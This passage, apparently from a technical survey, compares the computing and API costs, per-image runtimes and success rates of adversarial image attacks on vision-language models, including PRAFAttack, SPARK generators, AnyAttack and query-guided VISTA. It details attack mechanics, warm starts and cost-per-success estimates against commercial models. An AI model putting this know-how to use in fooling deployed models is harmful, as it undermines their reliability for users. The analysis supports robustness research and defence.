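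The appendix also reports that M-Attack-V2 takes 9.4% longer than M-Attack (24.1 seconds per image compared with 22.0) on a single RTX 4090 processing images in batches of 32. This measurement used two crops per step, while the main results used ten, so the runtime does not correspond to the main results' success rates. With two crops, M-Attack-V2's success rate was 13 points higher than M-Attack's on Claude 3.7 and 6 points higher on GPT-4o.

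Shahgir and colleagues put the ten-crop version at 1,366 TFLOPs per image, even with their three small encoders. At each step, each crop needs a forward and a backward pass (0.18 TFLOPs) and a comparison with three target images, whose forward passes take another 0.27. Over ten crops and 300 steps, this comes to 1,350 TFLOPs. Encoding the targets once per step and sharing them among the crops would reduce the total to about 620. The attacks in Zhao and colleagues' main test must have taken more than 1,366 TFLOPs, because they used four encoders, one of them far larger than the others.

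### What the extra computing bought

MPCAttack and PRAFAttack, both from 2026, take a different approach from M-Attack-V2. MPCAttack combines encoders trained in different ways: CLIP on captioned images, DINOv2 on images alone, and InternVL3-1B as part of a VLM. Encoders trained differently are less likely to share peculiarities, so a perturbation that works on all of them is more likely to work on the victim model.

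PRAFAttack uses the same mixture but also compares the encoders' intermediate layers, whereas earlier attacks compared only the final layer. It starts with a coarse version of the target and adds detail in stages, so that fine texture does not interfere with the first steps. It ignores the patches that match worst, because the source and target images rarely have the same layout.

Wang and colleagues compared the attacks at the 0.5 threshold, using 1,000 image pairs and timing them on A100 GPUs. The last column divides the time per image by the success rate on GPT-5.4:

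| Attack | Seconds per image | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 | Seconds per success, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 105 | 23.0% | 27.9% | 52.7% | 458 |
| FOA-Attack | 245 | 27.6% | 32.1% | 59.1% | 889 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 140 | 36.9% | 43.8% | 70.2% | 380 |
| MPCAttack | 85 | 38.3% | 62.5% | 72.4% | 222 |
| PRAFAttack | 109 | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% | 180 |

PRAFAttack takes only four seconds longer than M-Attack and succeeds more than two and a half times as often on GPT-5.4. Most of that advantage depends on the intermediate layers. When Wang and colleagues removed them in a test with 100 pairs, the success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36%. The attack with the highest success rate does not always take the least time per success. On Claude 4.7, MPCAttack needs 117 seconds per success and PRAFAttack needs 143.

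The table overstates how much the methods themselves differ, because they did not all use the same surrogates. M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 used only versions of CLIP. When Zhao and colleagues added InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to M-Attack-V2, its success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. With the same five encoders as MPCAttack, M-Attack-V2 had a success rate of 74% on Astra, compared with 48% for MPCAttack, and 62% on Sol, compared with 38%. An attacker who already has a working method may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of encoder than from using more steps or crops.

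PRAFAttack also did better than M-Attack-V2 when both used the same three encoders. In Shahgir and colleagues' tests on open models, PRAFAttack succeeded on 61.6% of images using 57.0 TFLOPs per image, while M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 50.5% using 1,366 TFLOPs per image. This is the clearest evidence that what an attack compares inside the encoders can matter more than how much computing it uses.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) presents a successor to FOA-Attack that succeeded on 82.1% of images against the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 70.5% for M-Attack-V2. In Wang and colleagues' test on the same model, PRAFAttack reached 86.0% and M-Attack-V2 reached 72.3%. The two tests may differ in their details, but they give no reason to think the newer attack is stronger than PRAFAttack.

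### GPU time and money

Suppose a rented GPU sustains 50 TFLOPs per second and costs $2 an hour, numbers chosen to make the result easy to rescale. PRAFAttack with five encoders would take 893.3 / 50 ≈ 18 seconds per image and cost about 1 cent. With three encoders, it would take just over a second and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Wang and colleagues measured 109 seconds per image for the five-encoder version, about six times as long, which costs 6 cents at the same rental price. The GPU did only about 8 TFLOPs of useful work per second.

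One reason for such gaps is that the steps must run in sequence, since each starts from the image the last one produced, and a single small image may not keep a large GPU busy. The runtimes for M-Attack-V2 fit this explanation. With two crops per step, the attack needs 3.3 times as much arithmetic as M-Attack by the paper's formula, yet it took only 9.4% longer, apparently because much of the additional work ran on GPU capacity that M-Attack had left unused.

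Some operations also take time but add little to the encoders' arithmetic count. Wang and colleagues attribute FOA-Attack's long runtime to its optimal-transport calculation. Cropping images and moving data in and out of memory also take time, and research code is often written for convenience rather than speed. M-Attack took 22 seconds per image in Zhao and colleagues' test on a consumer card and nearly five times as long, 105 seconds, in Wang and colleagues' test on data-centre GPUs. An attacker who tunes the code could probably bring the cost well below 6 cents.

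Using the measured time and the success rates from Shahgir and colleagues, the computing cost per success for PRAFAttack is:

| Victim | Success rate | At $2 per GPU-hour | At $10 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1% | 9 cents | 44 cents |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5% | 13 cents | 67 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9% | 19 cents | 95 cents |

A success against the hardest of the three models would cost less than a dollar even if the rental price were five times as high. A much stricter test of success would also add too little to the cost to deter anyone who wants a handful of images. On GPT-5.4, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts PRAFAttack's success rate from 60.8% to 17.7%, which raises the computing cost per success from 10 cents to 34 cents at $2 an hour.

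An attacker also needs little hardware. Zhao and colleagues used six RTX 4090 cards for their original experiments because they were comparing several attacks on many images. At 22 seconds per image, one card can run M-Attack on about 1,300 images in eight hours. The surrogate encoders are free to download, and so is the photograph collection that M-Attack-V2 searches for additional targets.

Computing becomes a serious expense only for people who need very large numbers of images. At 109 seconds each, 100,000 images would occupy one GPU for about four months and cost around $6,000 at $2 an hour. A website owner who wanted to protect a million photographs from automated scraping would need about three and a half years of GPU time, which would cost $61,000. A trained generator would avoid most of that expense because it doesn't have to solve nearly the same problem from scratch for each photograph.

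## Single-pass attacks compared with iterative attacks

The term "single-pass attack" covers two methods. In the older one, the attacker takes a single gradient step on a surrogate, which amounts to stopping an iterative attack after its first step. In the newer one, the attacker runs a trained generator once and needs no gradient for the new image. Someone has to train the generator beforehand, but only once.

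A single gradient step and one run of a generator take similar amounts of computing. With the three small encoders that Shahgir and colleagues use, the gradient step takes about 0.27 TFLOPs, which covers a forward and a backward pass for the altered image and a forward pass for the target. One run of their generator, SPARK, takes 0.161 TFLOPs, including the pass for the target. Both are far less than the 57.0 TFLOPs of a 300-step PRAFAttack with the same encoders.

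### One gradient step

A one-step attack spends the whole perturbation budget at once:

δ = ε × sign(∇S)

S is whatever the attacker wants to increase, such as similarity to a target image. Every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction given by the gradient. But the gradient only describes how the model responds to very small changes. The best direction may be different once all the values have moved, and a one-step attack never recalculates it.

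Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, measured the difference between one step and ten on three older models. They had full access to each model, accepted any wrong answer as a success and kept the perturbation very faint, at ε = 2/255. The table gives the models' accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

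| Task and model | Unaltered image | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph (CLIP) | 62.3% | 5.5% | 0.004% |
| Judging whether a text fits an image (ALBEF) | 79.9% | 39.1% | 5.7% |
| Comparing two images (BEiT-3) | 84.4% | 28.8% | 1.2% |
| Answering questions about an image (ALBEF) | 75.8% | 60.7% | 48.7% |

A one-step attack does more than half as much damage as a ten-step attack on every task, and about 91% as much on the first task. One step might be enough for an attacker who can switch to another image when the attack fails, but an attacker who must alter one particular photograph would want to use all ten steps.

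The choice of S also matters. The attack in the table pushes the image away from the text that describes it correctly. An older attack only pushes the image away from its own original representation, and it left CLIP with 15.3% accuracy after ten steps. The attack in the table reduced accuracy further in a single step.

These results are weak evidence about closed chat models, where the attacker has no gradients and usually wants a particular answer. One-step measurements on current chat models are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues report that a version of M-Attack-V2 with "FGSM" succeeded on 98% of images against GPT-4o. FGSM is usually the name of the one-step attack, but here it refers to the rule for each update, which the attack applies many times.

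*Chain of Attack* (2024) comes closer to the transfer setting. It computed targeted perturbations on CLIP and scored how well captions from another model, UniDiffuser, matched the target text. Unaltered images scored 40.2. The score rose to 61.8 after 10 steps, 73.7 after 50 and 75.2 after 100, so the first 10 steps produced about 62% of the total gain and the last 50 about 4%.

That curve flattens early, but at a level that is useless against newer models. When Wang and colleagues ran the same attack for 300 steps, it succeeded on none of 1,000 image pairs against any of six closed models, including GPT-4o. PRAFAttack, by contrast, was still improving between 300 and 600 steps. The number of steps worth running depends on the attack and the target model, and more steps will not make a perturbation that fits only its surrogate work on other models.

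### How AnyAttack trains a generator

An iterative attack optimises a perturbation separately for each image, whereas a generator trained on many images can produce one in a single pass. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained such a generator without labels. A frozen CLIP encoder converts a training image into 512 numbers, which the generator turns into a perturbation. The training program adds the perturbation to unrelated images, runs the results through the same encoder, and adjusts the generator so that the encoder represents the altered images like the first image and unlike the others in the batch. Each perturbation is added to five different images, which discourages the generator from relying on the details of any one.

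The first stage of training ran for 520,000 steps on three A100 GPUs, with 600 images per GPU at each step. That comes to about 936 million images, counting repeats. A second, much shorter stage adapted the generator to a smaller collection and could add two more encoders as surrogates. Adding them raised the success rate from 17.5% to 44.8% in a test where a model judged how a description of the target related to the altered image.

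After training, computing a perturbation for a new target takes one run of the encoder and one of the generator, about 0.013 TFLOPs by Shahgir and colleagues' count. The perturbation depends only on the target, so an attacker who wants thousands of photographs to look like the same harmless product can compute it once and add it to all of them. However, the generator cannot adapt the perturbation to each photograph.

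AnyAttack's perturbations are also easier to see. Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks at ε = 16/255. They told the participants that only half the images had been altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The participants picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, compared with 30% of those from M-Attack and 32% of those from M-Attack-V2. On average, AnyAttack changed pixel values by about 86% of the permitted maximum, and M-Attack by about 48%. AnyAttack takes less computation, but people who look at the image are more likely to notice the changes.

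### Why AnyAttack's success rates disagree

Published success rates for AnyAttack range from almost zero to more than a third:

| Test | Victims | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | The victim calls the target text at least partially relevant | 31%, 38% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Similarity threshold of 0.3 | 19%, 28%, 31% |
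| Wang and colleagues | Six closed models | Similarity threshold of 0.5 | 0.4% to 1.0% |
| Shahgir and colleagues | Six open models | Similarity threshold of 0.5 | 0.4% on average |

The lower threshold explains part of the gap between the second row and the last two, but not all of it. In Shahgir and colleagues' test, AnyAttack's average similarity score was 0.05. With that average, at most 0.05 / 0.3, or about 17%, of answers could have reached 0.3, and only if every other answer scored zero. The averages Wang and colleagues report for closed models, 0.023 to 0.044, allow at most 8% to 15%. But Zhao and colleagues found 22% to 39% when they repeated their test with 1,000 image pairs and five victims.

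A more lenient judge could account for some of the remaining difference, but Zhao and colleagues' keyword counts suggest that their images did carry more of the target. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched at least a quarter of the target's keywords for 48% of the AnyAttack images, compared with 13% or 14% for AttackVLM, which hardly works on this model.

The papers may have used different versions of the generator. Wang and colleagues describe AnyAttack's surrogate as "pre-training", while Zhao and colleagues list an ensemble, which suggests that only Zhao's group used the version with extra encoders. Those encoders helped so much in the original paper that the difference could matter a lot. The image collections also differed, and no experiment has isolated the cause.

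The disagreement between the tests changes how the attacks rank. In Zhao and colleagues' larger test, AnyAttack succeeded on 23% of images against GPT-6.1 Sol and the iterative M-Attack on 26%, which would make AnyAttack much better value. In the other two tests, AnyAttack was nearly useless. An attacker would have to try the available weights on the target model before relying on either result.

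### Diffusion models

Some attacks that use a generative model are still iterative. AdvDiffVLM, for example, uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. The attack guides those steps with gradients from surrogate encoders, so it needs repeated passes through them.

Wang and colleagues measured 112.5 seconds per image for AdvDiffVLM and 109.3 for PRAFAttack. AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 11.6% of images against GPT-5.4 and 32.2% against Claude 4.7, compared with 60.8% and 76.5% for PRAFAttack. A success against GPT-5.4 therefore took about 970 seconds of GPU time with AdvDiffVLM and 180 with PRAFAttack. AdvDiffVLM follows its own procedure instead of the usual limit on each pixel value, and its images had visible flaws.

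### How SPARK works

SPARK differs from AnyAttack in two ways: its generator also receives the source image, and it can improve its own output over several passes. Shahgir and colleagues start it from a random perturbation. At each pass, the network receives the source image, the three surrogates' representations of the target, the current perturbation and the number of the pass. It then predicts a correction:

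h_new = h_old + G(source, target, current perturbation, pass number)

δ = ε × tanh(h_new)

G is the network and h is an unrestricted version of the perturbation. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so δ can't exceed ε and the attack doesn't need the clipping step of projected gradient descent.

The training set contained 50,400 pairs of source and target images from 800 ImageNet classes. Training went through about 8.2 million examples, using each pair roughly 160 times. After every pass, the program scored the perturbation with a version of PRAFAttack's similarity measure and sent the gradients back through the frozen encoders to the generator. Replacing this measure with MPCAttack's lowered the four-pass generator's success rate from 53.4% to 41.6%.

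The generator is small (9.8 million parameters). Once trained, it uses only forward passes, without measuring how the surrogates respond to the altered image. An iterative attack gets that feedback at every step, which probably explains much of its advantage on unfamiliar photographs.

### SPARK against iterative attacks

The main comparison used six open VLMs that had not served as surrogates. Each test set had 1,000 image pairs, ε was 16/255, and an attack counted as successful if its similarity score reached 0.5. "Familiar classes" refers to new photographs of object types in the training set. The last column uses ObjectNet photographs of object types that were not in the training set.

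| Attack | TFLOPs per image | Familiar classes | Unseen ImageNet classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK, one pass | 0.161 | 42.2% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| SPARK, two passes | 0.232 | 47.7% | 35.3% | 15.4% |
| SPARK, four passes | 0.373 | 53.4% | 40.8% | 19.9% |
| SPARK, six passes | 0.515 | 54.9% | 42.8% | 20.7% |
| MPCAttack, 300 steps | 56.1 | 48.5% | 44.7% | 31.6% |
| M-Attack-V2, 300 steps | 1,366 | 50.5% | 49.7% | 30.7% |
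| PRAFAttack, 300 steps | 57.0 | 61.6% | 58.8% | 43.0% |

On familiar classes, one pass achieves more than two-thirds of PRAFAttack's success rate with about 1/350 of the computation. Four passes beat both MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2. However, this column overstates the generator's performance. Shahgir and colleagues paired each source class with one fixed target class, so the familiar test repeats combinations from the generator's training.

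The generator loses much more of its success rate than the iterative attacks do when the images change. Between the first test set and ObjectNet, the four-pass version loses 63% and PRAFAttack loses 30%. All three iterative attacks beat every version of SPARK on both unseen ImageNet classes and ObjectNet. An attacker whose photographs resemble the training set could use the generator alone, but one using arbitrary images from the web should expect results closer to those in the last column.

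Even on ObjectNet, SPARK with four passes needs only 1.9 TFLOPs per success, compared with 133 for PRAFAttack. But computing is so cheap that this advantage can disappear once the attacker has other expenses. Suppose that checking each image costs half a cent, roughly OpenAI's charge for an image of 1024×1024 pixels, and that a GPU sustains 50 TFLOPs per second at $2 an hour. At the success rates in the table, each success on familiar classes then costs about 0.9 cents with either attack. On ObjectNet, each success costs 2.5 cents with SPARK and 1.3 cents with PRAFAttack, because checking SPARK's extra failures costs more than computing PRAFAttack's gradient steps.

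### Why several passes beat a larger network

Four passes take more computation than one, which might alone explain the improvement. Shahgir and colleagues tested this with a wider one-pass network that has 35.5 million parameters and uses almost the same amount of computation (0.367 TFLOPs) as four passes of the small network. The wider network succeeded on 43.7% of the pairs from familiar classes, compared with 53.4% for four passes of the small one. On ObjectNet, it did slightly worse than the small network did with one pass (13.7% against 14.2%).

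Using a separate network for each of the four passes didn't help either. That version had four times as many parameters and scored better on the surrogates, both in training and on held-out images, but its success rate on the victims was only 50.8%. Sharing one network across the passes may prevent some overfitting to the surrogates, which also limits iterative attacks.

Running the four-pass network for up to 24 passes raised its success rate on familiar classes by only about one point. A few passes are therefore enough to achieve nearly all of what the method can do, though a single-pass generator falls substantially short of it.

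### A smaller perturbation budget

An attacker using an iterative attack can make a fainter perturbation by lowering one setting, the perturbation limit ε. A generator learns a pattern for a particular ε, and shrinking its output largely destroys the effect. When Shahgir and colleagues halved the perturbations from the 16/255 generator to fit ε = 8/255, the success rate on familiar classes fell to 2.6%. The best quick fix, clipping the perturbations after every pass, raised it only to 5.3%.

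A generator trained from the start at ε = 8/255 succeeded on 22.1% of familiar pairs, almost the same as PRAFAttack's 22.5%, so each new value of ε may require another full training run. Even with that training, the generator did badly on unfamiliar photographs, with a success rate of 8.9% on ObjectNet compared with PRAFAttack's 19.3%.

### Warm starts

An attacker can combine the two methods. Iterative attacks usually begin with a random perturbation, which contains no information about either image. In a warm start, the attacker begins with the generator's output instead and then runs the iterative attack as usual.

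With 50 steps from SPARK's output, PRAFAttack succeeded on 63.4% of familiar pairs, more than the 61.6% it reached with 300 steps from a random start. The total falls from 57.0 TFLOPs to about 10. An attacker can also keep all 300 steps and take the higher success rate:

| Attack, 300 steps | Familiar classes: random start | Familiar classes: SPARK start | ObjectNet: random start | ObjectNet: SPARK start |
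|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAFAttack | 61.6% | 69.0% | 43.0% | 52.0% |
| MPCAttack | 48.5% | 59.9% | 31.6% | 40.9% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 50.5% | 65.8% | 30.7% | 45.4% |

Starting from SPARK's perturbation helps PRAFAttack more on ObjectNet than on familiar classes, even though SPARK alone does badly on ObjectNet. A perturbation too weak to fool the victim can evidently still be a much better starting point than random noise. Part of the benefit is speed, so an attacker who starts from noise can recover some of it by running more steps. On familiar classes, PRAFAttack's advantage from the warm start shrinks from 7.4 points to 3.4 after 600 steps.

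SPARK also helps when the iterative attack uses surrogates that the generator never trained on. Shahgir and colleagues used it, unchanged, to start the five-encoder version of PRAFAttack and tested the results on three closed models:

| Victim | Familiar classes | Unseen ImageNet classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9% → 36.8% | 30.4% → 37.6% | 16.4% → 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1% → 72.1% | 64.7% → 70.0% | 45.9% → 49.6% |
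| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5% → 50.7% | 41.6% → 47.0% | 28.3% → 36.1% |

Over all 3,000 pairs, the gains were 4.3 points on GPT-6.1 Sol, 4.0 on Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.1 on Gemini 4 Argon. All three are much larger than chance would explain. The gain on GPT-6.1 Sol with ObjectNet photographs was only 0.9 points, which is negligible. The improvement saves little money. At 6 cents of computing per image, the cost of a success against GPT-6.1 Sol on familiar classes falls from 19 cents to about 16.

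The closed-model tests cover only warm-started attacks, so they don't show how often SPARK's output would fool these models without further optimisation. The open-model results are a poor guide to this rate, because even the five-encoder PRAFAttack does much worse on GPT-6.1 Sol than on the open models.

### When training pays for itself

Training a generator is a fixed cost, and Shahgir and colleagues give enough detail to check it. For a four-pass network, each training example needs four forward and backward passes through the generator and four through the surrogates. Backward passes through the generator count double, as usual in training. The total is

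4 × 3 × 0.071 + 4 × 2 × 0.090 ≈ 1.57 TFLOPs per example

For 8.192 million examples, the calculated total is 12.9 EFLOPs (an EFLOP is a million TFLOPs), close to the measured 13.1. The same amount of computation is enough for about 14,700 images with the five-encoder PRAFAttack or 230,000 with the three-encoder version.

The saving comes from needing fewer steps. In the five-encoder case, 100 steps from SPARK's output do about as well on the open models as 300 steps from a random start. Each image then takes 297.8 TFLOPs plus 0.4 for the generator, instead of 893.3. The attacker recovers the cost of training after

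13,100,000 / (893.3 − 297.8 − 0.4) ≈ 22,000 images

It takes many more images to recover the compute used in training if the iterative attack already needs little compute. With three encoders, replacing 300 steps with 50 warm-started steps saves only about 47 TFLOPs per image, so the savings match the training compute after roughly 280,000 images.

Both figures are based on counts of arithmetic operations and the assumption that each operation takes as long in training as in an attack. This probably overstates the cost of training the generator. Training can keep a GPU busy by processing images in batches, while the five-encoder attack in Wang and colleagues' timings ran at only about 8 TFLOPs per second. At a sustained 300 TFLOPs per second, training would take about 12 hours and cost $24 at $2 an hour. At 50 TFLOPs per second, it would take about three days and cost $146.

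A warm start that cuts two-thirds of a 109-second attack saves about 4 cents per image. At that rate, the attacker would recover the $24 training cost after about 600 images, or the $146 training cost after about 3,600. Both costs cover only the final training run, not the failed designs and comparisons that came before it.

### What published weights change

Shahgir and colleagues released SPARK's code and weights, so later users can skip the training. In the five-encoder case, the warm start saves them about two-thirds of the computing from the first image. The same generator also improved three attacks and worked with a set of surrogates it wasn't trained on, so many users can share one generator. An attacker who wants a different ε may still have to train a new one.

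Published weights help attackers and defenders most when they have very large numbers of images to process. Protecting a million photographs with the five-encoder PRAFAttack costs $61,000, but a warm start and 100 steps reduce that to about $20,000. Four passes of SPARK alone over the same photographs would take about two hours at 50 TFLOPs per second and cost about $4.

The $4 version protects fewer photographs. On ObjectNet, SPARK alone succeeded on 19.9% of pairs against the open models, while the five-encoder PRAFAttack succeeded on 53.6% from a random start. An attack counted as a success only if the model described a chosen target. A website owner who only wants to spoil the descriptions that a scraper collects has an easier task, so SPARK alone may protect more than 19.9% of the photographs.

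## The cost of querying the target model

An attacker with an account can send trial images to the target model and use its answers to improve the attack. Each answer costs a fraction of a cent, but some methods need hundreds or thousands of them. VISTA needs 121 per image. Against three commercial models, using their answers instead of free ones from a local model raised VISTA's success rate by only four to six percentage points.

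### What a text answer reveals

An attacker who improves an image step by step needs to know whether the latest change helped. Token probabilities would show this, but most interfaces return only text, which usually stays the same until the image is close to fooling the model.

Asking the model to rate its confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) gradually altered an image and repeatedly asked the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B how confident it was, from 1 to 100, that the image contained a dog. Nearly all the answers were 0, 5 or 95. The model was much better at comparing two versions of the image and choosing the one less likely to contain a dog. When it wrongly chose the new version, the two were almost equal, so the mistake did little harm to the attack. More often it missed a real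 improvement, which only slowed the attack.

The resulting attack is simple hill climbing. It alters a random square of the image, asks the victim to compare the new version with the old one, and keeps the change if the victim picks the new version. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 57 photographs with up to 1,000 queries each and ε = 32/255, twice the usual budget. An attack succeeded if the victim denied that the photograph contained its main object:

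| Victim | Queries alone | Transfer alone | Transfer, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Queries alone did better than transfer on only one model, Claude Haiku 3.5. They are more useful for continuing the attack on images where transfer has failed, especially against Claude Opus 4. Out of 100 images, transfer would fool Opus 4 with about 32, and queries on the other 68 would add about 33. At the 0.18 cents per query estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.6, running 1,000 queries on each of the 68 would cost about $120, or $3.60 per additional success. The true figure could be higher, because each query contains two images, or lower, because the attacker can stop as soon as an image works.

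The same search usually has a much higher success rate when the interface supplies token probabilities. The rate rose from 21.0% to 96.5% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 50.8% to 87.7% on GPT-4o mini, but fell from 28.1% to 10.5% on the largest Llama model tested. The GPT-5 mini and Claude interfaces did not supply probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they compare images better. The Qwen models fit that pattern, with success rates of 5.3%, 21.0% and 47.4% from smallest to largest. The smallest always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the two. However, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 was easier to fool with queries than the much larger Claude Opus 4.

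### Estimating a gradient from answers

An older approach tries to reconstruct the gradient that the interface withholds. AttackVLM has a version that does this, which Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, start from an image made by transfer. At each step, they add many random patterns to the image, one at a time, and measure how each pattern changes the similarity between the victim's answer and the target text. The estimate is

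gradient ≈ (1/(Nσ)) × Σ [s(x + σδ_n) − s(x)] × δ_n

where x is the current image, δ_n is one of N random patterns, σ is the strength of the patterns and s is the similarity of the answer to the target. Patterns that raise the similarity push the estimate towards themselves, and patterns that lower it push the estimate away. With 100 patterns per step and eight steps, each image takes about 800 queries.

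Adding queries to a transfer attack worked on the open models of 2023. LLaVA's answers had an average similarity to the target of 0.388 for unaltered images, 0.400 after transfer and 0.542 after the queries, so the queries produced nearly all of the gain. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried the method on newer commercial models, it succeeded on 3% of images against GPT-5, 2% against Gemini-3.5-Flash and none against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Transfer alone, with the same surrogate, succeeded on 4%, 1% and 3%. At their estimated price per call, 800 queries to GPT-5 cost about $1.02 per image, or $34 per success. Each image also took 20 minutes, compared with one minute for transfer alone.

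This failure is partly due to the number of adjustable values in an image. A 224×224 image has 150,528 of them, so 100 random patterns explore very few of the possible directions. Even if the victim model returned perfectly precise scores, the similarity between the estimated and true gradients would be only about √(100/150,528) ≈ 0.026, where 1 means the same direction. Text answers are far less precise, because a small change to the image often leaves the answer the same, and a commercial model may also reword its answer for reasons unrelated to the image.

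### Using answers to guide a transfer attack

VISTA needs much less information from the victim model. It computes exact gradients on the surrogate models instead of estimating them from the victim's answers. It uses those answers only to find which parts of the image affect the victim's output.

The attack first queries the victim model for a description of the intact photograph. It then covers part of the image with a grey square, in 40 different positions, and sends three queries about each version. One requests a neutral description, one tests whether the model recognises the target in the image, and one suggests the target to test whether the model agrees. That makes 1 + 3 × 40 = 121 queries. If covering a region changes the answers a great deal, the attack gives that region more of the perturbation budget and more weight in the gradient steps. It then runs the usual 300 steps on eight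 surrogate encoders.

VISTA uses squares of 32×32 pixels, and a photograph of 224×224 pixels contains only 49 of them. The queries have to rank 49 regions instead of estimating 150,528 separate values, which is probably why so few queries are enough.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested two versions on 100 images, counting successes at the lenient similarity threshold of 0.3. VISTA-Victim puts the 121 questions to the victim itself. VISTA-Proxy puts them to Qwen3-VL, running on the attacker's own hardware, and sends the victim nothing until the image is finished. The prices are the paper's own estimates:

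| Victim | API cost per image | VISTA-Victim | API cost per success | VISTA-Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.15 | 97% | $0.16 | 93% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | $0.21 | 85% | $0.24 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.21 | 70% | $0.30 | 64% |

Even at the stricter threshold of 0.5, each VISTA-Victim success against Claude costs only 69 cents in API fees. The attack succeeds on 31% of images at that threshold.

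The queries look less worthwhile when compared with VISTA-Proxy, which probes locally. Local probing takes about 2.7 minutes of computing per image, or 9 cents if a GPU rents for $2 an hour. Querying Claude instead, as VISTA-Victim does, costs 12 cents more per image and raises the success rate by six percentage points, so each additional success costs about $2. The gain is uncertain with only 100 images, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 54.2% to 72.7% for VISTA-Proxy and 60.4% to 78.1% for VISTA-Victim.

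At least on Claude, having a map of important regions matters more than who supplies it. Removing the map cut VISTA-Victim's success rate from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5 and from 85% to 83% on Gemini. GPT-5 and Gemini were easy to fool with surrogates alone, so an attacker gains little by investigating them first.

### Where more queries stop helping

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also varied the number of masked versions, and with it the number of queries:

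| Queries per image | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | API cost per image, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 90% | 79% | 59% | $0.11 |
| 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% | $0.21 |
| 241 | 97% | 86% | 72% | $0.42 |
| 361 | 96% | 87% | 71% | $0.64 |

Going from 61 to 121 queries on Claude costs about 11 cents more per image and raises the attack success rate by 11 percentage points, or roughly $1 per additional success. The next 120 queries cost 21 cents and add two points, which is more than $10 per additional success if the gain is real. Beyond 241 queries, the differences look like chance.

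VISTA-Victim, which used 61 queries to the target model, did slightly worse on all three models than VISTA-Proxy, which used 121 queries to a local model. An attacker who can make only a few queries to the target may therefore do better to query an open model many times instead.

AttackVLM still did worse than VISTA when given the same number of queries. With 61, 121 or 241 queries, it succeeded on at most 2% of images against any of the three models.

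### Cost per success with probing included

The paper's main timing for VISTA-Proxy, 6.35 minutes per image, covers the gradient steps but not the local probing. A separate table gives 15.15 GPU-hours for 100 images with probing included, or 9.09 minutes each. Dividing each time per image by the success rate gives the average time per successful attack, with and without probing. The adaptive version in the table stops the gradient steps once the image is close enough to the target, and its full time is based on the assumption that probing takes as long as in the standard version.

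| Attack | Minutes per image | Minutes per success, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minutes per success, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 1.12 | 12.4 (at 9% success) | 1.2 (at 96%) |
| FOA-Attack | 3.19 | 16.0 (20%) | 3.5 (92%) |
| VISTA-Proxy, gradient steps only | 6.35 | 9.9 (64%) | 6.8 (93%) |
| VISTA-Proxy, with probing | 9.09 | 14.2 (64%) | 9.8 (93%) |
| Adaptive VISTA-Proxy, gradient steps only | 3.28 | 5.2 (63%) | 3.6 (92%) |
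| Adaptive VISTA-Proxy, with probing | 6.02 | 9.6 (63%) | 6.5 (92%) |

On Claude, standard VISTA-Proxy appears cheaper than M-Attack, but M-Attack is cheaper once probing time is counted. Adaptive VISTA-Proxy remains the cheapest. The differences in money are small, since at $2 per GPU-hour a successful attack on Claude costs between 32 cents with adaptive VISTA-Proxy and 53 cents with FOA-Attack.

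The ranking of the attacks on Claude is also uncertain. M-Attack's 9% success rate has a wide confidence interval, so a success could take anywhere from 7 to 23 minutes. The probing time is uncertain too, because a variant of VISTA that ignores one of the four signals normally extracted from the answers took 12.9 minutes per image, even though it needs the same 121 answers. If standard VISTA-Proxy took that long, it would need 20 minutes per success on Claude, more than any other attack in the table.

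An attacker who wants to alter one particular photograph has a better reason to choose VISTA-Proxy. M-Attack fails on about ten of every eleven images against Claude, so it is reasonable to use eight times as much computing for VISTA-Proxy's 64% chance of success.

M-Attack, the simplest attack, is by far the cheapest on GPT-5. It needs 1.2 minutes per success, or about 4 cents of computing, while VISTA-Proxy needs about eight times as much, including probing. M-Attack is also the cheapest on Gemini-3.5-Flash, at 1.4 minutes per success.

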